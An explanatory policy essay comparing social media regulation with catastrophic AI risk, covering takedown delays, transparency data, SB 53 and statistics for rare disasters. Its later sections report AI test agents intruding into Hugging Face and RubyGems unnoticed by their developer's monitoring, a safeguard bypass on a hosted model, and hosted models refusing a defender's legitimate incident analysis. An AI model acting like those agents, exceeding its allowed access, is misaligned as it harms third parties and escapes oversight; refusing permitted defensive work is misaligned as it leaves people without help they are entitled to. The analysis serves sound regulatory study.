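# Diffuse social media harms and catastrophic AI harms: whether the same rules can handle both

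## Two kinds of harm and the rules written for the first

Social media regulation sets out what platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok must do about the material their users post. Most of it relies on three tools: removal of material after someone complains, published reports, and fines for companies that neglect their duties. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, American politicians have often cited social media when arguing about rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI harms resemble platform harms, but others, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon, differ in most of the ways that matter to a regulator.

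In the first of two invented cases, a user of a social network falsely writes that a named restaurant owner poisoned a customer. Several thousand people read the post over a weekend, bookings fall, and the owner complains. The network deletes the post, the owner sues the user, and a court awards damages. Some readers never see the correction, but most of the loss can be measured in money, and it mostly stops growing once the post is deleted.

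In the other case, a small group uses an AI model to fill gaps in its expertise, makes a chemical agent and releases it in a crowded station. Four hundred people die within a day. The police can arrest the group, the developer can change the model and a court can order compensation, but none of this can undo the deaths.

The restaurant owner's injury is a small part of a *diffuse harm*, which is spread over many people in small amounts and adds up over time. The attack is a *catastrophic harm*, a very large harm from one event or one chain of events. *Irreversible harm* is harm that nobody can undo or compensate at any realistic cost. Diffuse and catastrophic harms may or may not be irreversible. A single death is irreversible without being a catastrophe, and a language that dies out over three generations is lost gradually but permanently. A cyberattack, however, might destroy a billion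 dollars' worth of equipment that insurers replace within a year.

### Size, probability, speed and reversibility

People who call AI "risky" may have any of four properties in mind. Two of them are size, the total damage if the harm happens, and probability, the chance that it happens in a given period. Multiplying them gives the expected harm, which is useful but can be the same for very different risks. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 100,000. Expected deaths are 100 a year for both. After one year, a regulator can study the deaths the first technology has caused. The second has a probability of 0.999¹⁰, about 99 percent, of causing no deaths in a decade, and a regulator who relied on that record would judge it the safer of the two.

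Speed is the time between the start of a harm and when most of the damage has happened. It matters only relative to how quickly someone can step in. A post that takes a week to reach its audience is slow for a platform that deletes within a day, but fast for a court that needs a year. Large harms can also be slow, as with leaded petrol, which did enormous damage over decades. Reversibility concerns what anyone can still do about the damage afterwards.

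California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, shows how one legislature drew the line. The wording stands in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws. "Catastrophic risk" there means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time; the statute sets the bar at 10²⁶ computing operations in training.) The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

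- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets a number only for size. It describes probability as "foreseeable and material", covers speed at most indirectly through "single incident", and does not mention reversibility. So an attack that seriously injured 60 people would qualify even if all of them recovered, but a defect that killed one patient in each of a thousand hospitals, in unrelated incidents, would not. The legislature also excluded risk from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. If the group in the station attack had learned from its model only what it could have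 found in a library, the model's answers would not have counted.

### Where the three tools came from

Notice and takedown, the duty to remove specific material once someone has reported it, began as a bargain over copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* that section 512 of that 1998 law shields online services from monetary liability for their users' infringements if they promptly remove infringing material when the copyright owner reports it. Owners could get material removed without suing, and a young industry got legal certainty. By 2020, when the Office completed its *Section 512 Study*, services were receiving over a million notices a day. The Office found the system "unbalanced" but recommended no wholesale change.

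Germany applied the idea to criminal speech and added deadlines. The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (NetzDG, 2017) required networks with at least two million registered users in the country to remove manifestly unlawful material within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful material generally within seven days. The offences it covered included insult and defamation. The restaurant owner might still have waited longer, because networks could exceed seven days when unlawfulness depended on whether a factual claim was false. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA), which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, then made notice and action a duty of hosting services across the Union. The DSA and its German companion law replaced most of NetzDG, as the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages)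 explains in *Zu den rechtlichen Möglichkeiten in Deutschland, Zugangsbeschränkungen zu großen sozialen Netzwerken einzurichten* (2024).

A transparency report is a company's periodic public account of its risks, decisions or incidents. NetzDG required one every six months, starting with the first half of 2018, from any covered network that received more than 100 complaints a year. The network had to publish the number of complaints and the reasons for them, how many led to deletion, and how long deletion took, in bands from "within 24 hours" to "at some later point". The DSA also imposes a reporting duty on online intermediaries.

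Lawmakers added fines to make companies take the other duties seriously. The US copyright system has no regulator that issues fines, but a service that ignores notices risks losing its protection from liability and paying damages. The Bundestag set a maximum fine of €5 million, which rises tenfold for companies through a cross-reference to Germany's general law on regulatory offences. *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), a briefing by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, therefore gives the figure as €50 million. According to The Future of Free Speech (2023), another think tank, the authorities could punish failures to remove material only if they were systematic, so a network could not be fined for a single wrong decision about a post. The think tank also reports that they fined Facebook because its complaint form was too hard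 to find. Under the DSA, the maximum fine is 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, according to the law firm CMS's *DSA News Hub*.

SB 53, a law about catastrophes, uses two of the three tools but has no counterpart to takedown. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers that fail to do so face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, so the law does more than react. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before.

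### What the tools take for granted

Fines, reports and removal on complaint work well if a harm meets five conditions: somebody notices it, it recurs, a company can stop it item by item, society survives it, and someone can pay for it. All five hold reasonably well for the false post about the restaurant.

Takedown starts with a complaint. The German deadlines ran from when the network received one, so a network could leave unreported material up without missing a deadline. This is reasonable when victims know they have been harmed, as the restaurant owner soon will when customers mention the post. It is much less reasonable when the dangerous step is a private exchange between a user and an AI model, and the people it will harm don't know it happened.

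Recurrence matters most for reports and fines. A table of complaints sorted by reason and by time to deletion is informative because it summarizes thousands of cases, and "systematic failure" has no clear meaning for something that happens once. When a company receives a million notices a day, a mistake about one usually does little harm, and the next report can show whether the company has improved.

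A takedown notice has to identify the content to be removed. A social network can delete a post without disrupting the rest of the site, though copies may survive elsewhere and some people may already have read it. A model's ability to help with a chemical weapon is harder to isolate, because it depends on largely the same parameters as its ability to help with chemistry homework. A developer can refuse certain requests or close certain accounts, but not if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, copy and run its trained parameters.

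The sequence of complaint, investigation, fine and better conduct assumes that society survives the harm, because it needs courts, regulators and a company that still exist at the end. That assumption is safe for many of the events that SB 53 covers, since four hundred deaths would not threaten any of them. It fails only in the most extreme cases, such as the worst pandemics or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. A weaker version of the assumption, that the authorities can still put matters right when their proceedings close, is in doubt more often. EU legislators worried about this even for platforms. Recital 142 of the *Digital Services Act* says the European Commission may impose interim measures during an investigation to avoid developments "very difficult to reverse" by a decision at the end.

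The last assumption is that the defendant can pay for the harm it causes. Damages compensate victims only up to what the defendant owns, so a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little financial reason to worry about the excess. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Large platforms seldom face this problem with defamation awards. The DSA ties fines to a percentage of turnover, which tracks how much a company can afford. That is sensible for ordinary platform harms, but a fine set this way could fall far short of the damage from the station attack.

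These assumptions can fail separately, and a harm does not violate all of them just because it involves AI. Voice-cloning fraud, much like older kinds of fraud, is noticeable and frequent, and its victims can usually be compensated. The difficult cases are the AI harms for which several assumptions fail together.

The first question is whether after-the-fact rules, which act once harm has occurred or been reported, can handle catastrophic harm, or whether it calls for before-the-fact rules, such as a licence or a test that a company must pass before release. Before-the-fact rules can restrain companies that have so far hurt nobody. The second question is whether that is justified for AI because the possible harm is irreversible, and whether it was ever justified for social platforms for the same reason.

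### The comparison in politics

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a hearing on AI at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said, and it now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real" (transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). In Roll Call's paraphrase, lawmakers were still trying to deal with toxic content and online predators after the fact (*Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023).

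The AI harms Blumenthal listed that day were mostly diffuse: disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and answer in court for the harm they cause. He cited Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects platforms from most liability for what users post, as a mistake to avoid. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, came closer to distinguishing the two kinds of harm when he asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb.

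Blumenthal applied the same lesson to much larger harms at a later hearing that year. In *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, he spoke of pandemic-grade viruses, systems that resist being turned off, and human extinction, and warned against repeating the mistake of delay made with social media. His remedies now included a licensing regime for high-risk development and an agency that would be more than "a reactive body". The history of platforms supports his complaint about delay but gives much less support to licensing, since none of the three tools described above is a licence.

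Others who favour the comparison have drawn different lessons from it. In *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media Reform*, Carlton and Neikrie (2023) urged legislators to regulate product design and the business model behind it, which they thought would be more effective than regulating content or outcomes. Their argument counts against takedown rules even for social media. *Position: Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, recommends work on political bias, youth wellbeing and election integrity, where the harm is diffuse and the comparison is most natural.

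ITIF's January 2025 commentary *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* called the comparison a "false equivalency". ITIF argued that nobody can show early regulation would have produced a better internet, because people disagree about what a better internet would be. Some want platforms to remove more content, others less. Even when people agree on a goal, they disagree on how to reach it, as the long deadlock in Congress over a federal privacy law shows. Rules also have unintended effects, and greater liability would probably lead platforms to censor more. ITIF added that premature AI rules would carry a massive economic cost while the United States competes with China, and that government should start from specific harms that the market cannot handle.

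Much of this argument depends on the value of waiting. ITIF asked how policymakers could have agreed twenty years ago without the knowledge they have today. This is a serious point for the harms ITIF discusses, which involve children online, privacy and speech, because experience with platforms taught legislators things they could not have guessed in 2004. It is weaker for something like the station attack, where legislators would gain that experience only after people had died. But ITIF's doubts about prediction apply more to such an attack, because the rarer a disaster is, the less evidence there is for estimating how likely it is.

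## Notice and takedown when harm moves faster than removal

Suppose the false post about the restaurant owner goes up at eight on a Friday evening. The owner hears of it on Monday morning and complains at noon. A moderator decides the post is unlawful and deletes it at eight on Tuesday morning. The network took 20 hours to act on the complaint, less than the shortest deadline in Germany's NetzDG. But the post was online for 84 hours, and nobody at the network knew about it for the first 64.

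### Where the time goes

A takedown involves publication, detection, assessment, removal and sometimes an appeal, and the harm starts at publication. Software catches some illegal material during upload, and the platform learns of the rest through later checks or a notice from a user, a victim or an authority. There is no limit to how long detection can take, since a post that nobody reports can stay up for years.

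Assessment takes longest when it depends on information that isn't in the post. A moderator cannot tell from the text whether the restaurant owner poisoned a customer, and a statement that is criminal in one country may be legal in another. Removal takes seconds, whether the platform deletes the post everywhere or blocks it only where it is illegal. If the author appeals and wins, the platform can restore the post, but it will have lost the readers it would have had while it was down.

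Legal deadlines such as NetzDG's cover only the steps after the notice. The DSA has no such fixed deadlines, and platforms are to decide on notices "in a timely manner" and remove illegal content "expeditiously". Neither standard would have shortened the weekend delay in the restaurant owner's case.

### Five platforms in 2024

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, measured the delay from publication to removal. They used the EU's DSA Transparency Database, where platforms file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, with the dates of the post and the action. The data are self-reported and have gaps. From the 2024 filings, they kept only cases in which the platform gave illegality as the ground. That left about 408,000 records from YouTube, 90,000 from TikTok, 8,600 from Facebook, 3,000 from Instagram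 and 2,100 from Snapchat. They excluded X because its data showed suspicious patterns.

They fitted an exponential survival curve to each platform's delays, which gives the share of posts still online after t days as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean delay. Under this curve, the risk of removal is constant, so a post that has been up for a month is as likely to be removed tomorrow as one posted today. The last column below is calculated from the fitted curves.

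| Platform | Mean takedown delay | Illegal posts still online after a week |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days | 31% |
| Facebook | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 87 days | 92% |
| Snapchat | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 286 days | 98% |

The real delays have longer tails than the curves, so these means understate them. The means are also a poor way to rank the platforms, because copyright cases make up 92 percent of the YouTube records and have a mean delay of 276 days, while TikTok reported no separate copyright category. For hate speech, the delays are similar, at 12 days for YouTube and 10 for TikTok. But the mix of cases does not explain the whole difference between the platforms, since material endangering children stayed up for a mean of 88 days on YouTube and one day on TikTok. YouTube's mean for privacy violations is 2,362 days, more than six years. Some of those videos may have harmed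 no one until shortly before the complaint, for instance if the person shown in them changed their mind.

Researchers cannot ethically release illegal material to see how far it travels, so Truong and colleagues simulated its spread in an agent-based model, a program in which simulated users follow simple rules. The model has 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links from real Twitter data. At each step an account may post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing, and it is more likely to reshare messages that are appealing, recent and popular. One message in a hundred is illegal. Every illegal message has a constant chance of removal, set to match a chosen mean delay, and once removed it disappears from all feeds. The researchers tried mean delays from two hours to 739 days and compared the results with runs without removal.

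When the mean delay was under about nine hours, removal cut the share of illegal content in users' feeds, the number of people who saw any and the number of times people saw it, each by 95 to 100 percent. At a mean delay of one day, removal cut the number of people reached by only about 60 percent. Beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect on how much illegal content circulated. Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all have mean delays longer than that. A late takedown can still matter to a victim who wants an intimate picture gone, but by then most of the people who were going to see it already have.

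The thresholds of nine hours and 46 days come from the simulation, and real platforms may have different ones. The model leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user does not follow, which is a serious omission for a service such as TikTok. It assumes that illegal messages are as appealing as legal ones, although pirated films are probably more appealing and most users would never reshare images of child abuse. It also assumes that people do not post less when removal gets faster. The database cannot include illegal posts that no platform removed. The overall pattern is more reliable than the specific thresholds, since it held when the researchers varied how much illegal material there was, who posted it and how the network was connected.

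Most of the delay probably comes before anyone complains. Platforms' own DSA reports for 2024 mostly give a median of less than 24 hours between notice and action, and in national reports for Germany and Austria for 2022, platforms removed 80 percent of illegal content within 24 hours. These figures do not cover exactly the same material as the audit, but slow moderation cannot explain a gap as wide as that between a day and a month. A stricter deadline would shorten the time between notice and action, which is the smaller part of the delay.

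### The cost of haste

Moderators make more mistakes when they have less time. If a platform risks a penalty for leaving an illegal post up but not for deleting a legal one, deleting is the safer choice in every doubtful case. France's Avia law of 2020 required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, but the Constitutional Council struck the deadline down before it took effect. According to Truong and colleagues, the Council reasoned that unlawfulness is often not obvious and is for the competent authorities to assess, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge. The Council therefore found that the law violated freedom of expression.

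They also cite figures from The Future of Free Speech on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden during two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of those comments were legal. This is limited evidence of excessive removal, because some users deleted their own comments and platforms may enforce house rules stricter than the law. It does suggest that little of what platforms take down is illegal.

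They advise deleting only obvious cases at once and showing doubtful posts to fewer people while moderators decide. Mistakenly reducing a post's visibility harms its author less than mistakenly deleting it, and reducing the visibility of a harmful post prevents some of the harm it would do during the assessment. This approach still requires somebody to have noticed the post.

### How much a removal averts

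Whether a delay of one day is long depends on the harm. A simple formula, invented for illustration and not taken from the audit, makes the relation explicit. Suppose that a post does its damage at a rate that fades exponentially with mean duration h, so that e^(−s/h) of the damage is still to come at time s after publication. Suppose also that removal comes after a random, exponentially distributed delay with mean t, and that it stops all further damage. Averaging the damage still to come over the possible removal times gives

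share averted = ∫₀^∞ (1/t) e^(−s/t) e^(−s/h) ds = h/(h + t).

| Mean duration of harm (h) | Share averted if removal takes one day on average | Mean delay needed to avert 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 97% | 3.3 days |
| 1 day | 50% | 2.7 hours |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 67 seconds |

A platform that takes a day on average to remove posts is very effective against a rumour that circulates for a month, but almost useless against a livestream that does most of its damage in ten minutes. Even the 0.7 percent of harm averted depends on the few removals that happen by chance in the first minutes. If removal always took exactly one day, the share averted would be e^(−144), which is effectively zero.

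The formula also implies a limit on how much harm deadlines can avert. Suppose a harm lasts one day on average and is reported after five days on average. A network that deleted every post as soon as it was reported would still avert only 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent, of the harm. To avert more, it would have to find the posts sooner.

The formula predicts less benefit from fast removal than the simulation does. A 60 percent reduction at a delay of one day corresponds to a mean duration of a day and a half. With that duration, the formula predicts an 80 percent reduction at nine hours, while the simulation gave about 95 percent. The gap is probably due to resharing, because deleting a post early also prevents other users from copying it, and the formula assumes that nobody adds to the damage.

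The formula gives the wrong answer for harm that happens all at once, but for a different reason. In the station attack from the previous section, nobody dies until the group releases the agent. Setting h to a few minutes implies that intervention is nearly hopeless, but the group may have consulted the AI model weeks earlier, and the police could have prevented every death in that time. Intervention only has to come before the release. If the release comes D days after the model's help, and intervention takes t days on average with the same exponential pattern, the chance of intervening in time is 1 − e^(−D/t). If the release comes two weeks after the help and the mean delay is six days, that chance is about 90 percent.

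If a platform prevents 90 percent of the damage from ten thousand defamatory posts, courts and apologies can deal with the remaining tenth. But a 90 percent chance of stopping one attack still leaves a one-in-ten chance of all four hundred deaths. Stopping the attack would also require an arrest or the seizure of the materials, because the group's members would still know the model's answers after their conversation with it was deleted.

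### Withdrawing a model

An AI developer that hosts its model can take it down for everyone, because users send their requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Anthropic switched off its flagship model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launching it on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. As Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

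The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Before restoring the model, Anthropic added a classifier, a second AI system that screens requests, but left the core model unchanged. The classifier was added to recognize prompts using the reported technique and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of test cases. This is about as close as a hosted model comes to notice and takedown, since the company blocks the specific problem somebody reported and leaves the rest of the service running.

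The suspension shows that withdrawal can be quick, since Anthropic acted on the day the order came. It was also blunt, because every customer lost the model for more than two weeks over a technique that Anthropic called narrow. The company said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that no developer could release an advanced model if each isolated bypass led to a recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. But if it was right about the other models, switching off Fable 5 removed little of the capability that worried the government. The suspension also could not take back whatever users had already obtained between 9 and 12 June.

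Takedown cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can withdraw its own copy and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, which stops new downloads from those sites. But anyone who already has the file can keep running it on their own computers, share it and ignore later safety updates. Deleting most of the copies would not help much, because a group planning an attack needs only one. By contrast, if a platform removes 95 percent of the copies of a defamatory video, it prevents a large part of the remaining harm, because each copy accounts for a small share of the viewers.

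The independence that makes open weights impossible to recall also helps people with good intentions. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets, needed AI help to analyse an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that hosted models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting records of an attack from an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Fable 5 was among them. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing firm Z.ai, on its own machines, where nobody outside could block the work. An attacker using the same model would have been equally hard to block. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

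### When there is nothing to delete

The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision) that OpenAI had been testing. Deleting a post or file would not have ended the harm. Hugging Face had to fix the weakness they had used, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but the agents had gained access to some internal datasets, which the repairs could not undo.

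The incident's dates show how quickly the people who could have stopped the agents learned what the agents were doing. Most of the dates come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's technical report. The date the intrusion ended comes from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in which Satter, Seetharaman and Cai cite Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face.

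| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The main phase of the agents' activity begins | −3 |
| 11 | The intrusion at Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 13 | The intrusion ends | 2 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible | 5 |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data was affected | 6 |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | 8 |
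| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |

Hugging Face did well by the standards of the takedown audit. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, which controlled the agents, identified them a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it on its own systems before the two teams made contact. Satter and colleagues date the companies' first contact about the hack to around 20 July, which fits with the customer enquiry three days earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that their report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say which.

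A duty to act within an hour of a notice would not have helped, because Hugging Face did not know whom to notify. In its 16 July disclosure, the company said it had not identified the model behind the attack. The victim of a defamatory post can complain to the network hosting it, which can delete the post, but an agent that has left its developer's systems may carry nothing that shows whom to contact, and identifying its operator can take longer than the attack.

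OpenAI's monitoring should have closed this gap, but Forlini reports that it failed to alert the researchers running the test. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Satter and colleagues the company often runs several evaluations at once, and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses language models to pick out serious signals from its security records. It has since changed its alerts so that such a signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI says it has broadened its monitoring. It also shut down its testing systems to assess the damage, and deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. These measures may prevent a repeat, but they came too late to limit this attack.

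This was a test with weakened safeguards, and one incident cannot show how long developers usually take to notice such behaviour, but later discoveries point the same way. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI employees learned that its AI was behind malicious activity at RubyGems, a software repository, only after an outside group had found it. The sources for that account are two unnamed people.

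The same report describes evidence from Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, that OpenAI's agents were already probing Hugging Face on 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed that day's event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described. Nobody has found evidence of a breach in May. Wiedermann-Moeller thinks noticing the activity then could have prevented the July attack, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Noticing it would have given OpenAI 59 days before the intrusion began, compared with the two days Hugging Face needed to stop the intrusion.

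## What transparency reports can show about rare disasters

The figures for takedown delays in the previous section came from the statements of reasons that platforms file in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In August 2026 its front page listed 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms over 180 days, or about 240 a second. A regulator can count these statements, although nobody could read them all.

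### Counting a common harm

Suppose an auditor draws a million posts at random from a social network and finds that 10,000 are illegal. The estimated prevalence is p = 1 percent, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.01 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 0.98 and 1.02 percent. If next year's sample gives 1.05 percent, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the auditor can report that the share has grown. Even with a sample of 10,000 posts, the auditor could estimate the share to within about 0.2 percentage points.

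The EU database does not allow this calculation, because it covers only the posts that platforms acted on, not how many they checked or how many illegal ones they missed. If removals double in a month, users may have posted more illegal material or the platform may have hired more moderators. In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) examined the database's design and 3.52 billion statements from 20 months. They concluded that the database lacks key data for monitoring the spread of illegal content, which is one of its three official purposes.

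The figures platforms file are often unreliable. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. X filed 466,400 statements, although it listed 2.05 million actions in its report for a partly overlapping period of only 54 days. X also reported that automated systems took 74 percent of its actions against accounts, but none of its statements mentioned automation. The share of automatic removals at TikTok was 45 percent in its report and 95 percent in its statements. Facebook reported that 94 percent of its content removals were automatic, yet filed no statement describing a fully automated decision. Trujillo and colleagues think some of these gaps arose because platforms interpreted the form differently.

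*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), which covers 1.58 billion decisions around the 2024 European Parliament election, found that the early flaws were still there about a year after the launch. Many of the platforms' separate reports do not explain how the company compiled its statistics, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). *Trading nuance for scale*, which analyses 439 million statements, is more favourable and concludes that researchers and civil society can make good use of the database despite its shortcomings. The discrepancies at X support that conclusion, because outsiders could find them only once X had to publish two sets of figures.

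Better forms could solve many of these problems. Trujillo and colleagues suggest making some optional fields compulsory, and lawmakers could also require platforms to check random samples of posts. But even better forms can't produce a useful count of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

### The rule of three

Surgeons face this difficulty when an operation has never gone disastrously wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised them that after n operations without a disaster, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a disaster can therefore claim only that the risk is probably below 1 percent.

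The formula, known as the rule of three, follows from the chance of a clean record. If every trial carries the same independent probability p of disaster, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

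Now let each trial be a year. To show from the record alone that a disaster is rarer than one in 10,000 a year, a regulator would need about 30,000 years without one. ChatGPT was released roughly four years ago. Four trials are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), puts the upper limit after four years without a disaster at 53 percent a year. Hardly anyone believes the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is that high, but a four-year record cannot rule it out.

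Regulators can sometimes gather experience faster by watching many similar systems at once. Four hundred nuclear reactors produce 400 reactor-years of experience every year, so they would take 75 years to produce 30,000 reactor-years. This works to the extent that the reactors are alike and fail independently. It works less well for AI models because developers replace them every few months, and a clean record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Models from different companies may also share a weakness, in which case they would not fail independently.

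Counting conversations instead of years adds no information about the annual risk, because it only divides the same period into smaller trials. After a billion harmless conversations, the upper limit is three disasters per billion. If users hold another billion conversations next year, the limit for that year is still three disasters.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to relying on the count alone. They argue that analysts usually know more than the number of trials without an event and should include that knowledge in a Bayesian estimate. They also warn that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations. Including prior knowledge is good advice for an attack like the one on the station in the first section, because chemists know a great deal about how hard such an agent is to make. But the estimate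 then rests mainly on their knowledge, so two experts who disagree about the difficulty will still disagree after reading a transparency report that lists no attacks.

The argument also applies to a complaint about SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, said that the bill made developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Four years without a demonstrated catastrophe are almost certain if the annual risk is one in 10,000, and 92 percent likely if it is one in 50. The absence of a demonstrated catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for the association's view, and it doesn't support the view that the risk is high either.

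### When one loss outweighs all the others

Past losses can mislead even when there are many of them. Suppose a technology does $1 million of damage in an ordinary year and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand. The true average is about $11 million a year. A ten-year record has a 99 percent chance of containing only ordinary years, in which case its average is $1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure. If the record includes a disaster, its average is at least $1 billion, more than 90 times the true figure.

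Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the average. In extreme cases, where the chance of a loss greater than x falls only in proportion to 1/x, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. Real losses are limited because there is only so much to destroy, but the limit may be far above any loss on record. There have been too few AI disasters to show how heavy the tail is. The average harm from defamation is easier to estimate because no single post accounts for much of the total damage.

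### Learning from near misses

Aviation and nuclear power also have few disasters to learn from, so their regulators collect reports of near misses, incidents that did little damage but could have led to a catastrophe. Near misses are common enough to study statistically.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

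The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, looks for patterns and sends alerts. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

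A report is of little use if nobody acts on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. According to the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then pressed the company to send other plants clearer instructions. It had not sent them when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

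The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close serious incidents came to disaster. Analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that, given what failed in an incident, further failures would have damaged the core. Adding up these chances and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the accident rate, even if no accident has happened. If 1,000 reactor-years produce 200 incidents, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents is 0.02, or one per 50,000 reactor-years. If no accidents happened in those 1,000 reactor-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

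All of this extra precision comes from the model of the plant, so any error in the model carries into the estimate. If one fault can disable two safeguards, multiplying their separate failure rates makes an accident look far too unlikely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying cautious upper limits makes an accident look too likely, because the pessimism compounds.

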